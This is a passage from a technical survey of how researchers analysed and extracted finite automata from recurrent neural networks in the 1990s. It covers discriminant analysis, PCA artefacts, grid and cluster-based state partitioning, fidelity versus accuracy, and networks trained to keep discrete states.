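The ratio is 0 if the groups have the same mean along v, and 1 if the points within each group all have the same value along v. The best directions are eigenvectors of S⁻¹B, and G groups give at most G − 1 useful ones. If the analyst groups the four points of the earlier example by output, the ratio is 0 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second, so the method selects the coordinate that PCA ranks last.

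Wiles and Bloesch, in *Operators and curried functions*, applied the method to a simple recurrent network with five hidden units. Each sequence began with a code for AND, OR or XOR (exclusive-or), followed by a string of bits. At every bit, the network had to apply the chosen function to that bit and its previous output. The task needs six states, one for each combination of function and last output. During training, Wiles and Bloesch added five "hint" units to the output layer, whose targets specified the information the network had to preserve. The trained network was correct on every eight-bit sequence and on test sequences of 50 bits.

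They then defined six groups, one for each combination of function and output. Component 1 of the discriminant analysis separated the three functions, and component 3 separated outputs of 0 from outputs of 1. Together, these two components showed six distinct regions, which matched the states of the minimal automaton.

They also drew every transition that each input caused, which a cluster tree does not show. The code for AND took the network from anywhere in the plot to the region for AND with output 1. A 0 moved it from that region to the one for AND with output 0 and left it in the same region everywhere else. A 1 switched it between the two XOR regions and moved it from OR with output 0 to OR with output 1.

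The analysts partly determined this result by choosing the six groups and using the hints to train the network to keep the relevant information. But when Wiles and Bloesch found the groups by cluster analysis and then ran the discriminant analysis, they got a similar picture, so the regions did not depend on the labels alone.

Bullinaria found a more general problem, which is that with fewer points than dimensions, some direction will separate almost any grouping. For 160 hidden states from his 300-unit network, the direction that best separated long from short *i* had a separation ratio of 1.0000, but so did the best direction for two randomly assigned groups. With all 511 examples, the ratio was 0.98 for the true groups and 0.61 for random ones, but the direction for the true groups still misclassified new words that the network pronounced correctly. It lay at 113 degrees to the direction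 given by the output weights, so it had little to do with how the network distinguished the sounds. In a network with 30 hidden units, the angle was only 24 degrees.

By this standard, the separate regions that Wiles and Bloesch found were probably not due to chance. Their training sets had 700 patterns, too many for random groups to form six separate regions in five dimensions. Bullinaria's comparison with random groups is a useful check for any method that searches for a direction matching labels chosen in advance.

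### Curves that smooth data produce

PCA can also produce orderly curves from data that have no such order. Konstantin (2012) posted a short program that makes a list of 250 numbers from 50 random levels, each repeated five times, and then makes 1,000 copies of the list, each shifted by a random number of places. The principal components of the copies are sine waves, although the original list is random. This happens because the covariance between two places, averaged over all shifts, depends only on the distance between them, and any matrix with this property has sine and cosine waves as its eigenvectors.

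Shinn (2023), in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, warned neuroscientists that the same thing happens with signals that change smoothly over time or space. It can also happen with hidden states that change gradually, because the similarity of two such states depends mostly on how many steps separate them. Their projections then look like waves over time.

Even a random walk traces a smooth curve when plotted along its principal components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that the projection of an n-step walk onto component k at step t is proportional to cos(πkt/n), and confirmed this with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, a plot of component 2 against component 1 is a parabola. It looks like a process that changes course halfway, although every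 step was random. This can happen even when the first two components hold a high share of the variance. In a long walk, the variance along component k falls as 1/k², so the first two hold about 76 per cent.

Elman's plots are probably not examples of this. He computed his components from the hidden states for a whole training set, and the states jumped from one region to another as nouns and verbs alternated. The risk is greater for a single long trajectory whose states change slowly.

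Noise can also make component 1 misleading. *Uncertainties in Signal Recovery from Heterogeneous and Convoluted Time Series* (2024) considers data that vary along one special direction, with equal random noise in all N dimensions. When N and the number of time steps T are both large, and the signal is too weak relative to the noise, component 1 is at right angles to that direction. How strong the signal must be depends on the ratio of N to T. Elman's ratio was very favourable, with 70 dimensions and tens of thousands of words. An analyst who records a few hundred states from a network with thousands of units has a much less favourable ratio.

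In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) illustrate the problem with three sets of points that have the same principal components. One is a plain oval cloud, another is a mixture of several clouds, and the third is a line drawing of a dinosaur. More flexible methods can find structure that PCA misses, but they have their own artefacts. Dyer and Kording cite evidence that jPCA, a variant designed to find rotations in neural activity, can find rotations where none exist.

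Some researchers have since argued that their own plots pass Shinn's test. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) analyses a network trained on nuclear physics data, which learns a vector for each number of protons in an atomic nucleus. Phantom oscillations typically have a different frequency on each component, with the lowest frequencies on the components that carry the most variance. The first two components of the proton vectors instead separate even from odd numbers and also show a periodic pattern. The even-odd split is the stronger evidence, because smoothness would place neighbouring numbers close together, and the split moves them apart. The periodic pattern is less persuasive on its own, because proton numbers are ordered and a smooth arrangement of ordered values can also produce waves.

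## 1991 to 1996: extracting an automaton by dividing up the state space

In 1991, two groups described ways to extract an automaton with a complete transition function, which can classify new strings, unlike a cluster tree or a plot. Both methods divide the state space into regions, treat each region as a state, and use the network's steps between regions as the transitions. Giles and his colleagues used a regular grid, while Watrous and Kuhn drew boundaries that depended on the recorded activations. Some of the automata classified strings more accurately than the networks they came from, which made extraction look powerful but made it less clear what the automata describe.

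### Dynamic state partitioning

Giles and colleagues called their method dynamic state partitioning. It assumes that as a network learns a regular language, its hidden states gather in fairly well-separated regions that correspond to the states of some DFA. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a whole number q, the quantization level, and cut the range of each of the N hidden units into q equal intervals. This divides the state space into qᴺ regions.
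2. Find the region that contains the network's initial hidden state. This region becomes the start state, and the initial hidden state becomes its stored vector.
3. From the stored vector, run the network for one step on each symbol of the alphabet, and note the region in which each new hidden state falls.
4. If that region is new, make it a state of the DFA and store the hidden state that entered it. If the region already has a state, draw the transition to that state and discard the new vector.
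5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each stored vector, in the order in which the search found them. This order makes the search breadth-first.
6. Stop when every stored vector has been through step 3 and no region is new.
7. Mark each state as accepting or rejecting according to the network's output for its stored vector, then minimize the DFA.

In symbols, let r(h) be the region that contains the hidden state h, f_a the network's update on the symbol a, and v_R the first vector to enter region R. The transition function is then

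δ(R, a) = r( f_a(v_R) )

The networks in these experiments also read a special symbol at the end of each string, and their output counted only after that symbol. Forcada (2002) notes, in the entry *Giles et al. (1992)* of his online survey, that this is equivalent to adding a separate output layer. The network then does not have to keep its answer in one hidden unit while it is still reading.

Omlin and Giles illustrate the method with two hidden units and q = 3 intervals per unit, which gives nine square regions. The same grid can be used for the "no 000" language, with the intervals low (below 0.33), middle, and high (above 0.67). The activations in this table are invented, and the first unit is also the output.

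| State | Region | Stored vector | Accepts? | After 0 | After 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high, low | (0.82, 0.10) | yes | (0.78, 0.45), state 2 | (0.90, 0.15), state 1 |
| 2 | high, middle | (0.78, 0.45) | yes | (0.70, 0.85), state 3 | (0.90, 0.18), state 1 |
| 3 | high, high | (0.70, 0.85) | yes | (0.15, 0.82), state 4 | (0.85, 0.22), state 1 |
| 4 | low, high | (0.15, 0.82) | no | (0.10, 0.90), state 4 | (0.12, 0.40), state 5 |
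| 5 | low, middle | (0.12, 0.40) | no | (0.10, 0.78), state 4 | (0.10, 0.36), state 5 |

The search starts in state 1. Reading 0 leads to a new region, which becomes state 2, and reading 1 leads back to the region of state 1. The search continues until both symbols lead from state 5 to regions it has already found. By then it has reached five of the nine regions in ten network steps. States 4 and 5 reject whatever follows, so minimization merges them, which gives the automaton with states A, B, C and D.

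With q = 2, the boundary on each unit is now at 0.5, so (0.82, 0.10), (0.78, 0.45) and (0.90, 0.15) all lie in one region. Both symbols lead from the start state back to itself, so the search ends with a one-state automaton that accepts every string. The network distinguishes a string ending in one 0 from a string ending in 1, but this grid is too coarse to show it. With q = 4, the search again finds five states, which reduce to the correct four.

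### Why the search stays small

The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of units. Six units with q = 4 give 4,096 regions, and ten units with q = 10 give ten billion. But the search only processes the regions it reaches, running the network once per symbol for each, so its running time depends on how many it reaches. Giles and colleagues report that this number is usually far below the maximum. One would expect this if training gathers the hidden states into a few clusters, leaving most of the grid empty.

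The grid's boundaries don't depend on where the clusters lie, which can cause two kinds of error. If a boundary cuts through a cluster, the DFA gets two states instead of one, though minimization can merge them if they behave the same way. If two clusters fall in one region, they become a single DFA state, and no later step can separate them.

A finer grid gives the search more chances to go wrong, so it isn't always safer. Suppose a cluster spans twenty small regions, and the stored vector of one of them lies near the edge and leads somewhere unusual. That region's state is then no longer equivalent to the other nineteen, and neither are any states whose future depends on it, so minimization leaves a large automaton.

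An odd q has another drawback when a hidden unit is also the output, because the middle interval for that unit contains the threshold of 0.5. One region can then hold both accepted and rejected hidden states, and the DFA gives them all the label of the stored vector.

The stored vectors also limit how much of the network's behaviour the DFA can reflect. Each one is a hidden state that the network reaches after reading the string that leads to it in the search. In the example, the search runs the network on only ten strings (0, 1, 00, 01, 000, 001, 0000, 0001, 00010 and 00011), so the DFA's answers for all longer strings are extrapolations.

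These extrapolations can be wrong. After 001, the example network is at (0.85, 0.22), in the region of state 1, and the search discards that vector. If a 0 took the network from there to the region of state 3 instead of state 2, the network would behave as if it had read one 0 too many, and might reject 00100. The DFA would still accept this string, because its transitions from state 1 are based only on the first vector that entered the region. The order in which the search tries the symbols can also change which vector comes first, and Giles and colleagues note that different orders could produce different DFAs.

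### Recovering an unknown language

Extraction is easier to trust if the analyst does not know the answer beforehand, so Giles and colleagues had a program generate a random ten-state automaton and did not look at it. They took the first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order, labeled by the program, and trained four second-order networks on them, two with six hidden units and two with ten. Each network started with a small subset of the strings. Whenever it had learned its current set, or had made 1,000 passes through it, they added ten of the strings it still got wrong. Both ten-unit networks and one of the six-unit networks learned their training strings.

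Giles and colleagues then extracted DFAs at several quantization levels. One ten-unit network gave a ten-state DFA at q = 2, and the six-unit network gave the same DFA at q = 2, 3 and 4. The DFAs from other values of q all differed from each other and usually had more than 100 states. They looked for the smallest DFA that recurred across networks and values of q, and chose the ten-state one as their guess. They then checked it against the program's automaton, and the two were the same.

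The grid is very unlikely to have produced this match by chance. Giles and colleagues cite an estimate of n·2ⁿ·nᵖⁿ/n! for the number of different DFAs with n states and p symbols, which is about 3 × 10¹⁷ for ten states and two symbols. The extracted DFA must therefore contain a great deal of information from the training strings, and that information could only have reached it through the network. This is good evidence that the method detects something the network has learned, but weaker evidence that the network behaves like the DFA on every string.

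The networks misclassified some of the 65,535 test strings, usually less than 1 per cent, while the DFA made no errors. If "alphabetical order" lists shorter strings first, the training set included every string of up to eight symbols, and more than 98 per cent of the test strings were new.

The same paper extracted DFAs during training from a network with four hidden units that was learning the "no 000" language. Early in training, the extracted DFA had few states. The number then rose and was larger for higher values of q. Once the network had learned the language, the number fell to four for every plotted value of q. Agreement across values of q therefore suggests that the result does not depend on one choice of grid. Before minimization, the DFAs still differed from one another, even when they had the same number of states.

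### Choosing one automaton

Since a network can yield a different DFA for each q, the analyst needs a rule for choosing among them. One rule is to choose the DFA that recurs across networks, but this requires training several networks. Giles and colleagues also suggested choosing the DFA that performs best on the training set, although they had little experience with this because their networks usually learned the training set perfectly. *Heuristics for the Extraction of Rules from Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin, Giles and Miller, 1992) presented a heuristic for extracting good rules from a single network. It also reported a correlation between how well a network generalized and the rules that could be extracted from it.

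Omlin and Giles studied the choice more thoroughly in 1996. They trained 125 networks, 25 on each of five training sets of different sizes. They extracted DFAs from each network with q from 2 to 10, which gave up to nine candidates per network. Their rule was to discard every DFA that misclassified a training string and choose the smallest of the rest.

In the invented example, the rule discards the one-state DFA from q = 2 if the training set contains a string with 000. It then selects the four-state DFA that both q = 3 and q = 4 produce. Preferring small automata guards against the opposite error, since a DFA with hundreds of states can fit the training strings but reflect where the grid lines happen to fall.

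When the networks were trained on 1,000 strings, they made errors on 4.59 per cent of test strings of 1,000 symbols, while the DFAs chosen by the rule made errors on 0.02 per cent. Processing a string that long could easily involve even a single wrong transition, so the low error rate suggests that nearly all the chosen DFAs were correct.

The results were weak with training sets of 50 and 100 strings. For the ten-state language of the earlier study, for example, 50 yes-or-no labels cannot single out one automaton among 3 × 10¹⁷, because they can form only 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, patterns. A hundred labels could in principle, but the labels of similar strings carry overlapping information. With so little data, a network can fit every training string without having learned the language, and a small DFA that also fits them may not match the language either.

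The rule uses the correct labels of the training strings and involves no further comparison with the network. If the network has learned its training set perfectly, a DFA that agrees with the labels also agrees with the network on those strings. On all other strings, the rule favours a simple DFA whether or not it agrees with the network. This is reasonable for finding the target language if one expects it to have a small automaton, as these languages did. It is less suitable for studying how the network differs from the target.

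### Boundaries that move when they conflict

Watrous and Kuhn ran a set of strings through the trained network, recorded every hidden state, and made a histogram of each hidden unit's activations. They then placed a boundary halfway between each pair of neighbouring peaks, so the number and width of the intervals can differ from unit to unit. A state's label is the list of intervals in which its activations fall.

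They next went through the strings and filled in a transition table, and revised the boundaries whenever they found one of two conflicts:

- Two hidden states with the same label go to different states on the same symbol. The analyst moves or removes boundaries so that the two destinations merge.
- Two strings end in the same state, but the network's answers differ. The analyst moves or adds boundaries so that the state splits.

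After each change, they started again with an empty table. An output of at least 0.9 counted as accept, an output of at most 0.1 as reject, and anything between as uncertain.

Dynamic state partitioning would miss both conflicts because it uses only one vector per region. Watrous and Kuhn's procedure checks every recorded transition, so a finished table agrees with the network on all the recorded strings. The procedure can also fail, and they say that if no set of boundaries works, the network may have no interpretation as a finite automaton. The possibility of failure is an advantage over a grid search, which always returns some DFA.

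Their first repair rule merges the destinations when two hidden states share a label but lead to different places. This is questionable, because the shared label may be wrong, in which case splitting the current state would be better. Merging favours a smaller automaton but might remove a distinction that the network makes. The second rule can restore that distinction if it affects the network's answer on a recorded string.

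In most of their experiments, Watrous and Kuhn used a simpler approximation. They kept a list of reference vectors, and gave a hidden state the label of a reference vector if each of its activations was within a threshold θ of the vector's corresponding value. A hidden state that matched none of the reference vectors became a new one. They raised θ to merge states and lowered it to split them. The values that worked ranged from 0.1 for one network to 0.00001 for another.

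The networks often learned the languages poorly. Watrous and Kuhn trained 35 networks on Tomita's own training strings, five for each language, and only four, two for language 1 and two for language 2, were correct on all strings of up to ten symbols. A fifth perfect network came from training on about a tenth of all strings of up to ten symbols for language 4. They extracted a correct automaton from all five, though in some cases no choice of boundaries gave the smallest automaton directly.

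The imperfect networks give better evidence of how closely the extracted automata match the networks. One network for language 1, which should accept any number of 1s, failed on strings of nine and ten 1s. The automaton extracted from it accepted only strings of fewer than eight 1s. This cutoff was slightly off, but the automaton did reflect the network's failure on long strings. A method that imposed the expected answer would have returned the correct two-state automaton instead.

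Watrous and Kuhn got the opposite result with another network for language 1, the one described earlier that began to oscillate and failed on one hundred 1s. With θ = 0.06, they extracted a correct automaton from it. They acknowledged that an extracted automaton may be correct even though the network might fail on very long strings. Checking every recorded transition had not revealed the failure, because it first appeared on strings much longer than those they had recorded.

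### When the automaton is better than the network

Giles and colleagues attribute the difference to accumulating errors. A DFA state is either exactly right or wrong, so the machine is as reliable after a thousand symbols as after ten. A hidden state is a list of continuous values, and a small deviation at one step carries into the next. *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) attributes the decline on long strings to unstable internal representations of the DFA states, an instability to which the sigmoid function and the recurrent connections both contribute.

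A network with one hidden unit can show the effect. Suppose that reading a 1 changes the activation from h to σ(6h − 3.45), that the network starts at 0.90, and that it accepts when h is above 0.5. The activation is 0.88 after one symbol, 0.79 after ten, 0.71 after twenty and 0.53 after 25, but it falls to 0.44 after 26 and then settles near 0.04. The network therefore accepts strings of up to 25 1s and rejects all longer ones. If the offset were 3.40 instead of 3.45, the activation would settle near 0.82 and the network would accept any number of 1s, so a test on short strings would not distinguish the two networks.

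Dynamic state partitioning does not distinguish them either, unless the grid is very fine. With q = 2, the first step, from 0.90 to 0.88, stays in the same interval, so the search draws a loop and stops, and the DFA accepts any number of 1s. With q = 10, the search finds one more state before it draws the loop. Even with q = 100, it stops after a few symbols, because the successive activations 0.819 and 0.812 fall in the same interval. Each step is at least about 0.006 until after the network has started to reject. With q = 200, the intervals are narrower than that, so the search follows the whole descent and the DFA correctly rejects the twenty-sixth 1.

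The coarse DFA recognizes the correct language, but the network does not, and the fine DFA reproduces the network's errors. If the training strings had at most 15 symbols, both DFAs would fit them, and Omlin and Giles's rule would choose the coarse one because it is smaller.

The coarse DFA does better because it in effect rounds the hidden state after every symbol. Whenever the network's state enters a known region, the DFA replaces it with the vector stored for that region, which the network reached after a short string. This removes the accumulated drift. From 1993, other researchers built similar rounding into the networks during training.

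Drift does not explain every error. The language 4 network that wrongly accepted 000 and 1000 made no mistakes on strings of 5 to 15 symbols, so its errors cannot have built up over time. Watrous and Kuhn point out that the strings it got wrong were short and missing from the training data. Giles and colleagues report only a total error rate for the random ten-state language. Counting errors by string length would have been a simple way to check their explanation, since drift should cause more errors on longer strings.

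Networks also don't always perform worse than the automata extracted from them. Giles and colleagues had trained some that made no errors on any string they tested. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* (Manolios and Fanelli, 1994) tested first-order networks on strings of up to 1,000 symbols and often found no errors. In such cases a correct DFA agrees with the network on every test string, so there is no need to choose between accuracy and fidelity.

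When a DFA is more accurate than its network, each string that only the DFA classifies correctly lowers its fidelity to the network. In Omlin and Giles's results, the networks misclassified 4.59 per cent of the long strings and their DFAs misclassified 0.02 per cent. They therefore disagreed on between 4.57 and 4.61 per cent of the strings, so the fidelity was about 95.4 per cent.

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and resolves it by separating two goals, disregarding fidelity when the aim is to obtain good rules by using a network and accuracy when the aim is to understand the network. Giles and colleagues mostly pursued the first goal, since they describe the network as a tool for extracting a DFA that represents the unknown grammar. Finding the smallest DFA that fits a set of labelled strings is computationally hard (NP-complete), so a network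 that often leads to the right one is useful even if it makes mistakes itself.

For the second goal, the DFA's higher accuracy is a reason for caution, because it means that the DFA and the network classify some strings differently. One can still argue that the network has learned the automaton but carries it out imprecisely. The recovery of the unknown ten-state automaton supports this view, as does the correlation that Omlin and colleagues found between generalization and the extracted rules. But the one-unit network has no stable accepting state for repeated 1s, while the DFA does. Here the DFA corrects a flaw in the network's dynamics, so anyone who relied on the DFA would expect the network to accept a string that it rejects. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* went further and argued that these methods can return illusory finite-state machines.

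## 1993 to 1996: training networks to keep discrete states

Small deviations in a hidden state can add up over a long string until the state crosses the border of its region. The clusters that an analyst finds on short strings may therefore not be stable states. Between 1993 and 1996, several researchers tried to prevent this by making the network's states discrete during training or by setting its weights directly from an automaton.

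### Drift on long strings

Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks*, found that the hidden states of second-order networks form clusters during training, but that the clusters become unstable as the test strings get longer. Their conference paper on the same work, *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, describes a network with four hidden units that learned the "no 000" language from 100 random strings of up to 15 symbols. By the end of training, its hidden states lay in well-separated clusters. Zeng and colleagues grouped the states with k-means, which sorts points around a chosen number of centres, in this case about 20. They then ran the network for one step from each centre to find the transitions. After minimization, this gave the correct automata for the languages they tested.

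They next ran the same network on strings of up to 50 symbols. After about 15 symbols, the hidden states began to leave their clusters and spread out along curves, until the clusters merged. The same thing happened in 14 of 15 trained networks, not counting those trained to imitate a vending machine that accepts any series of coins worth more than 30 cents. That machine accepts all long series, so a network can classify them correctly without keeping its states apart.

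The error rates that Omlin and Giles report for their random ten-state language also rise with string length at first. Networks trained on 1,000 strings misclassified 0.84 per cent of strings with up to 15 symbols and 4.61 per cent of strings with 100. If errors had accumulated steadily, the rate would have kept rising, but it was 4.59 per cent for strings of 1,000 symbols. Perhaps the unstable networks had already failed within 100 symbols. Random strings may also have brought many hidden states back to the right region, since in many automata some sequences of symbols lead to the same state whatever the starting state.

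### A step function in the feedback path

The simplest remedy is to train an ordinary network and then round its hidden activations before feeding them back. Zeng and colleagues tried this on the "no 000" network, rounding each activation to 0 or 1. The network had classified all its training strings correctly, but with rounding it got only 85 per cent right, and did worse on longer strings. Its clusters of hidden activations did not lie at the corners of the cube, so rounding moved the hidden state to points where the trained weights no longer produced the right transitions.

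They therefore included the rounding in training. When the network reads the symbol a, each hidden unit computes

hᵢ(t) = σ( Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ⁽ᵃ⁾ Sⱼ(t−1) )

Sᵢ(t) = 0.8 if hᵢ(t) ≥ 0.5, and 0.2 otherwise

Only the rounded values S return to the network at the next step.

Ordinary gradient descent cannot train such a network because it relies on how much the error changes when a weight changes slightly, and with a step function that change is almost always zero. For example, if a unit's total input is 0.4, h is 0.60 and S is 0.8. Raising the input to 0.5 raises h to 0.62 but leaves S at 0.8, so nothing later in the network changes. At the threshold, S jumps and has no slope.

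Zeng and colleagues kept the step function when running the network but used the slope of the sigmoid when updating the weights. In the example, this slope is 0.24. The slope is greatest at the threshold, so the units that a small change could switch receive the largest corrections. Zeng and colleagues call the result a pseudo-gradient and describe it as a heuristic hint. It is not the gradient of the network's actual error, so an update can leave the error unchanged or increase it.

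The method worked on the languages tested. A trained network with N units has at most 2ᴺ hidden states, which is 16 for four units. The network for "no 000" used six of them, and minimization reduced its automaton to the correct four states. The analyst no longer has to choose a quantization level or a number of clusters, because every point the network reaches is a state.

Zeng and colleagues write that, once such a network has learned the automaton, it will classify strings of any length correctly. This is true only if it learned the right automaton, since training on a finite set can also produce a stable but wrong one. The rounding makes it possible to check. Zeng and colleagues minimized the network's automaton and compared it with the target, and a match shows that the network classifies every possible string correctly. One can also test whether two hidden states are equivalent, since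 with at most 16 states it is enough to try continuations of up to 14 symbols.

The discretized networks needed about 30 per cent more passes through the training data on average, but their stopping rule was stricter. They had to reach zero error on every string, while an ordinary network could stop when its error on each string was below 0.2. In the two runs on "no 000" that Zeng and colleagues plot, the discretized network finished after 27 passes and the ordinary one after 52.

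In *Discrete recurrent neural networks for grammatical inference*, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth later added an external stack with discrete symbols so that the same approach could learn some languages that no finite automaton recognizes.

### Discrete states with noise

Das and Mozer objected that rounding leaves the error surface flat in most places and discontinuous in others. They also thought clustering after training was unreliable, because training does not ensure that the hidden states fall into natural clusters. Their network, DOLCE ("dynamic on-line clustering and state extraction"), adjusts its clusters and weights together.

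DOLCE assumes that the task needs a finite set of true states, c₁ to c_T, each a point in the state space. Every hidden state h is one of these points plus Gaussian noise, which comes from inaccurate weights. If qᵢ is the probability of true state i before observing h, and sᵢ² is the variance of its noise, the density of hidden states is

p(h) = Σᵢ qᵢ gᵢ(h)

gᵢ(h) = (2πsᵢ²)^(−N/2) exp( −|h − cᵢ|² / 2sᵢ² )

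The density has one bump for each true state. After each symbol, the network computes the probability that h came from each bump, using Bayes' rule, and replaces h with the average of the true states weighted by these probabilities:

P(i | h) = qᵢ gᵢ(h) / Σⱼ qⱼ gⱼ(h)

h̃ = Σᵢ P(i | h) cᵢ

Choosing the single most probable state would bring back the step function. The average changes smoothly with h, so gradient descent still works.

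Suppose a network with one hidden unit has true states at 0.2 and 0.8, with equal probabilities and equal noise, and that h is 0.6. The replacement depends on the standard deviation of the noise:

| Noise s | Probability of the state at 0.8 | Value that replaces 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.80 |

The unit stays roughly midway between states when there is a lot of noise, but when there is little, it moves to the nearest true state, which removes any drift since the last symbol.

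Das and Mozer start with wide bumps and narrow them as the network learns. They divide every variance by a common factor β, which is proportional to 1/E, where E is the error on the training strings. As E approaches zero, the variances do too, and the average becomes a choice of one true state. This builds in the assumption that low training error means accurate weights. A network that has fitted the training strings in the wrong way also gets narrow bumps and becomes just as discrete.

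The number of states does not have to be known in advance. Das and Mozer set T to a large value and give all the bumps equal probabilities. Training then minimizes

C = E − λ Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ

The second term is λ times the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal and zero when a single state has all the probability. With four states, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39, if all are equally probable, and about 0.69 if two are equally probable and the other two have zero probability. Training therefore tends to remove states that do not help reduce the error. The constant λ sets the strength of this effect, and Das and Mozer chose it separately for each language to make training likely to succeed.

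### A comparison on the Tomita languages

Das and Mozer compared five approaches on the seven Tomita languages:

- an ordinary recurrent network with no clustering
- a network with rigid rounding during training, similar to that of Zeng and colleagues
- an ordinary network whose hidden states they clustered after training
- DOLCE with an unsupervised clustering method, Forgy's algorithm, which ignores the training error
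- DOLCE with the Gaussian mixture described above

All five approaches had the same architecture apart from the clustering. Each language had 50 to 150 training strings, the longest of which had 5 to 10 symbols. For each approach and language, Das and Mozer trained ten networks from different starting weights. They then tested each network on 3,000 new strings, half of them members of the language.

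Both versions of DOLCE misclassified fewer strings than the other approaches, and the version with the Gaussian mixture consistently did better than the one with Forgy's algorithm. DOLCE's advantage over clustering after training suggests that the timing of the clustering matters.

In their comparison, however, Das and Mozer replaced every training run that failed to converge, and they don't report how many there were. A method that rarely learned its training strings could therefore still score well. They also used their own version of the network with rigid rounding, so its result is weaker evidence about the original network.

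They don't give the lengths of the test strings either, so readers cannot tell which errors came from drift and which from learning the wrong language. Language 1 has exactly one string of each length, so its 1,500 positive test strings must either include strings of roughly 1,500 symbols or contain many repeats, and these two kinds of test set would test stability very differently.

Das and Mozer also tried DOLCE on records of a software development process, in which each symbol stood for one operation. They doubted that a small automaton could describe these noisy data, but in preliminary tests DOLCE's predictions were at least three times as accurate as those of a standard recurrent network. Restricting a network to discrete states may therefore improve its predictions even when the source of the data is not a simple automaton. If so, the improvement is not evidence that the source is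 a simple automaton.

### Machines with outputs on their transitions

Clustering after training remained in use. In *Learning and Extracting Initial Mealy Automata with a Modular Neural Network Model*, Tiño and Sajda (1995) applied it to machines that translate strings instead of accepting or rejecting them. A Mealy machine produces an output symbol on every transition, so its output depends on both the current state and the input symbol. For example, a Mealy machine that repeats its input one step late needs only two states over the alphabet 0 and 1, one for each possible previous symbol. If the outputs belonged to the states instead, it would need four, because each state would have to store both the symbol to output now and the one to output next.

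Tiño and Sajda trained a recurrent network on examples of correct translations, then presented the training set again and divided up the hidden states with a self-organizing map. This map is a second, simple network, whose units they connected in a star. Each unit holds a point in the state space. For each hidden state, the nearest point moves closer to it, and the points of connected units also move closer, but less. The points spread out over the areas that the hidden states occupy, so the resulting regions fit the data better than a regular grid would. But the map does not change the recurrent network, so it cannot prevent drift.

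### Building a stable network from an automaton

Zeng and colleagues thought that representing discrete states with continuous values was inherently unstable. Omlin and Giles showed otherwise in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*. They start from a DFA, set the weights of a second-order network with ordinary sigmoid units, and prove that the network accepts the same language on strings of any length.

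The network has one unit for each of the n states of the DFA and one output unit. The unit for the current state should be near 1 and those for the other states near 0. For each transition δ(qⱼ, a) = qᵢ, the weights for the symbol a are as follows, where H is a positive number called the rule strength:

- The weight from unit j to unit i is +H.
- If the transition leaves qⱼ, the weight from unit j to itself is −H.
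- The weight from unit j to the output unit is +H if qᵢ accepts and −H if it rejects.

Every unit has an offset of −H/2, and all other weights are zero. For the "no 000" automaton with H = 10, the activations are:

| String so far | A | B | C | D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 00 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.992 | 0.008 | 0.992 |
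| 000 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.993 | 0.000 |

The low activations are not exactly zero, and the proof has to show that they never build up. The simplest case is a unit whose only input is its own last activation, such as unit D while the network reads 1s. Each step changes its activation x to σ(Hx − H/2). With H = 3, a unit that starts at 1 falls to 0.82, 0.72 and 0.66 and approaches 0.5. A unit that starts at 0 rises to the same value, so the network gradually loses the distinction between high and low. With H = 10, the high activation settles at 0.993 and the low one at 0.007, however many symbols follow.

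The difference depends on the function's fixed points, the values of x that a step leaves unchanged. At x = 0.5, the slope of the function is H/4. If H is at most 4, the only fixed point is 0.5, and every activation approaches it. If H is greater than 4, the function also has a low and a high fixed point, and activations move away from 0.5 towards one of these. The one-unit network in the previous section eventually rejected long strings of 1s because it had no high fixed point.

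In a larger network, a unit that should be low also receives small signals from other low units. In the worst case, n units with the same low activation x feed into it, and its next activation is σ(Hnx − H/2). If H is large enough for this function to have a low fixed point, an activation that starts at 0 cannot rise above that point. Omlin and Giles derive a formula for the minimum H, which is 4 for n = 1, about 11.5 for n = 10 and about 16.9 for n = 100. The required weights therefore grow much more slowly than the network.

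For high activations, the worst case is a unit that receives a single high signal, weakened by its own previous low activation. Omlin and Giles find a lower bound for this case in the same way. If H is large enough for both bounds to hold and for the output unit to be correct, the network's states always stay distinct.

The requirement is often less strict, because most units receive signals from only a few others. It depends on the largest number of states from which one symbol leads to the same state. For "no 000" this number is three, because a 1 leads from A, B and C to A. Omlin and Giles also built a network from a random DFA with 100 states and tested it on 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols. It made no errors once H exceeded 6.3. They found that an H of about 6 was enough for random automata of any size, but automata in which many transitions lead to one state needed larger values.

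The construction also uses few units and weights. For 100 states and two symbols, it needs 101 state units and at most 600 weights, while an earlier construction by Paolo Frasconi and colleagues, which used first-order networks, could need up to 698 units and 21,594 weights. Omlin and Giles's proof also covers networks whose remaining weights are small random numbers instead of zeros, which is the case when a known automaton is inserted before training. Šíma's *Analog Stable Simulation of Discrete Neural Networks* (1997) addressed the more general problem of imitating networks of threshold units with networks of continuous units.

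### What discreteness costs

These methods make extraction more trustworthy by changing the network. A network with a step function in its feedback path is a finite automaton, so its states and transitions can be read off with perfect fidelity. But we learn little from this about a network trained without the step function. The fall from 100 to 85 per cent after rounding shows that two networks with the same architecture and training task can use the state space differently. Researchers who later added discrete bottlenecks to trained policies faced the same difficulty when they tried to explain the original policy.

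Kolen objected in *Fool's Gold* that networks of step units form clusters only in the sense that a digital circuit does, because its designer chose components that force the voltages into two groups. Clusters in a network of step units are therefore no evidence that training tends to produce discrete states. The objection applies less to the transitions between states. The step function limits a four-unit network to 16 points, but training determines which points the network uses and where each symbol takes it. The network therefore still learned the correct automaton for "no 000".

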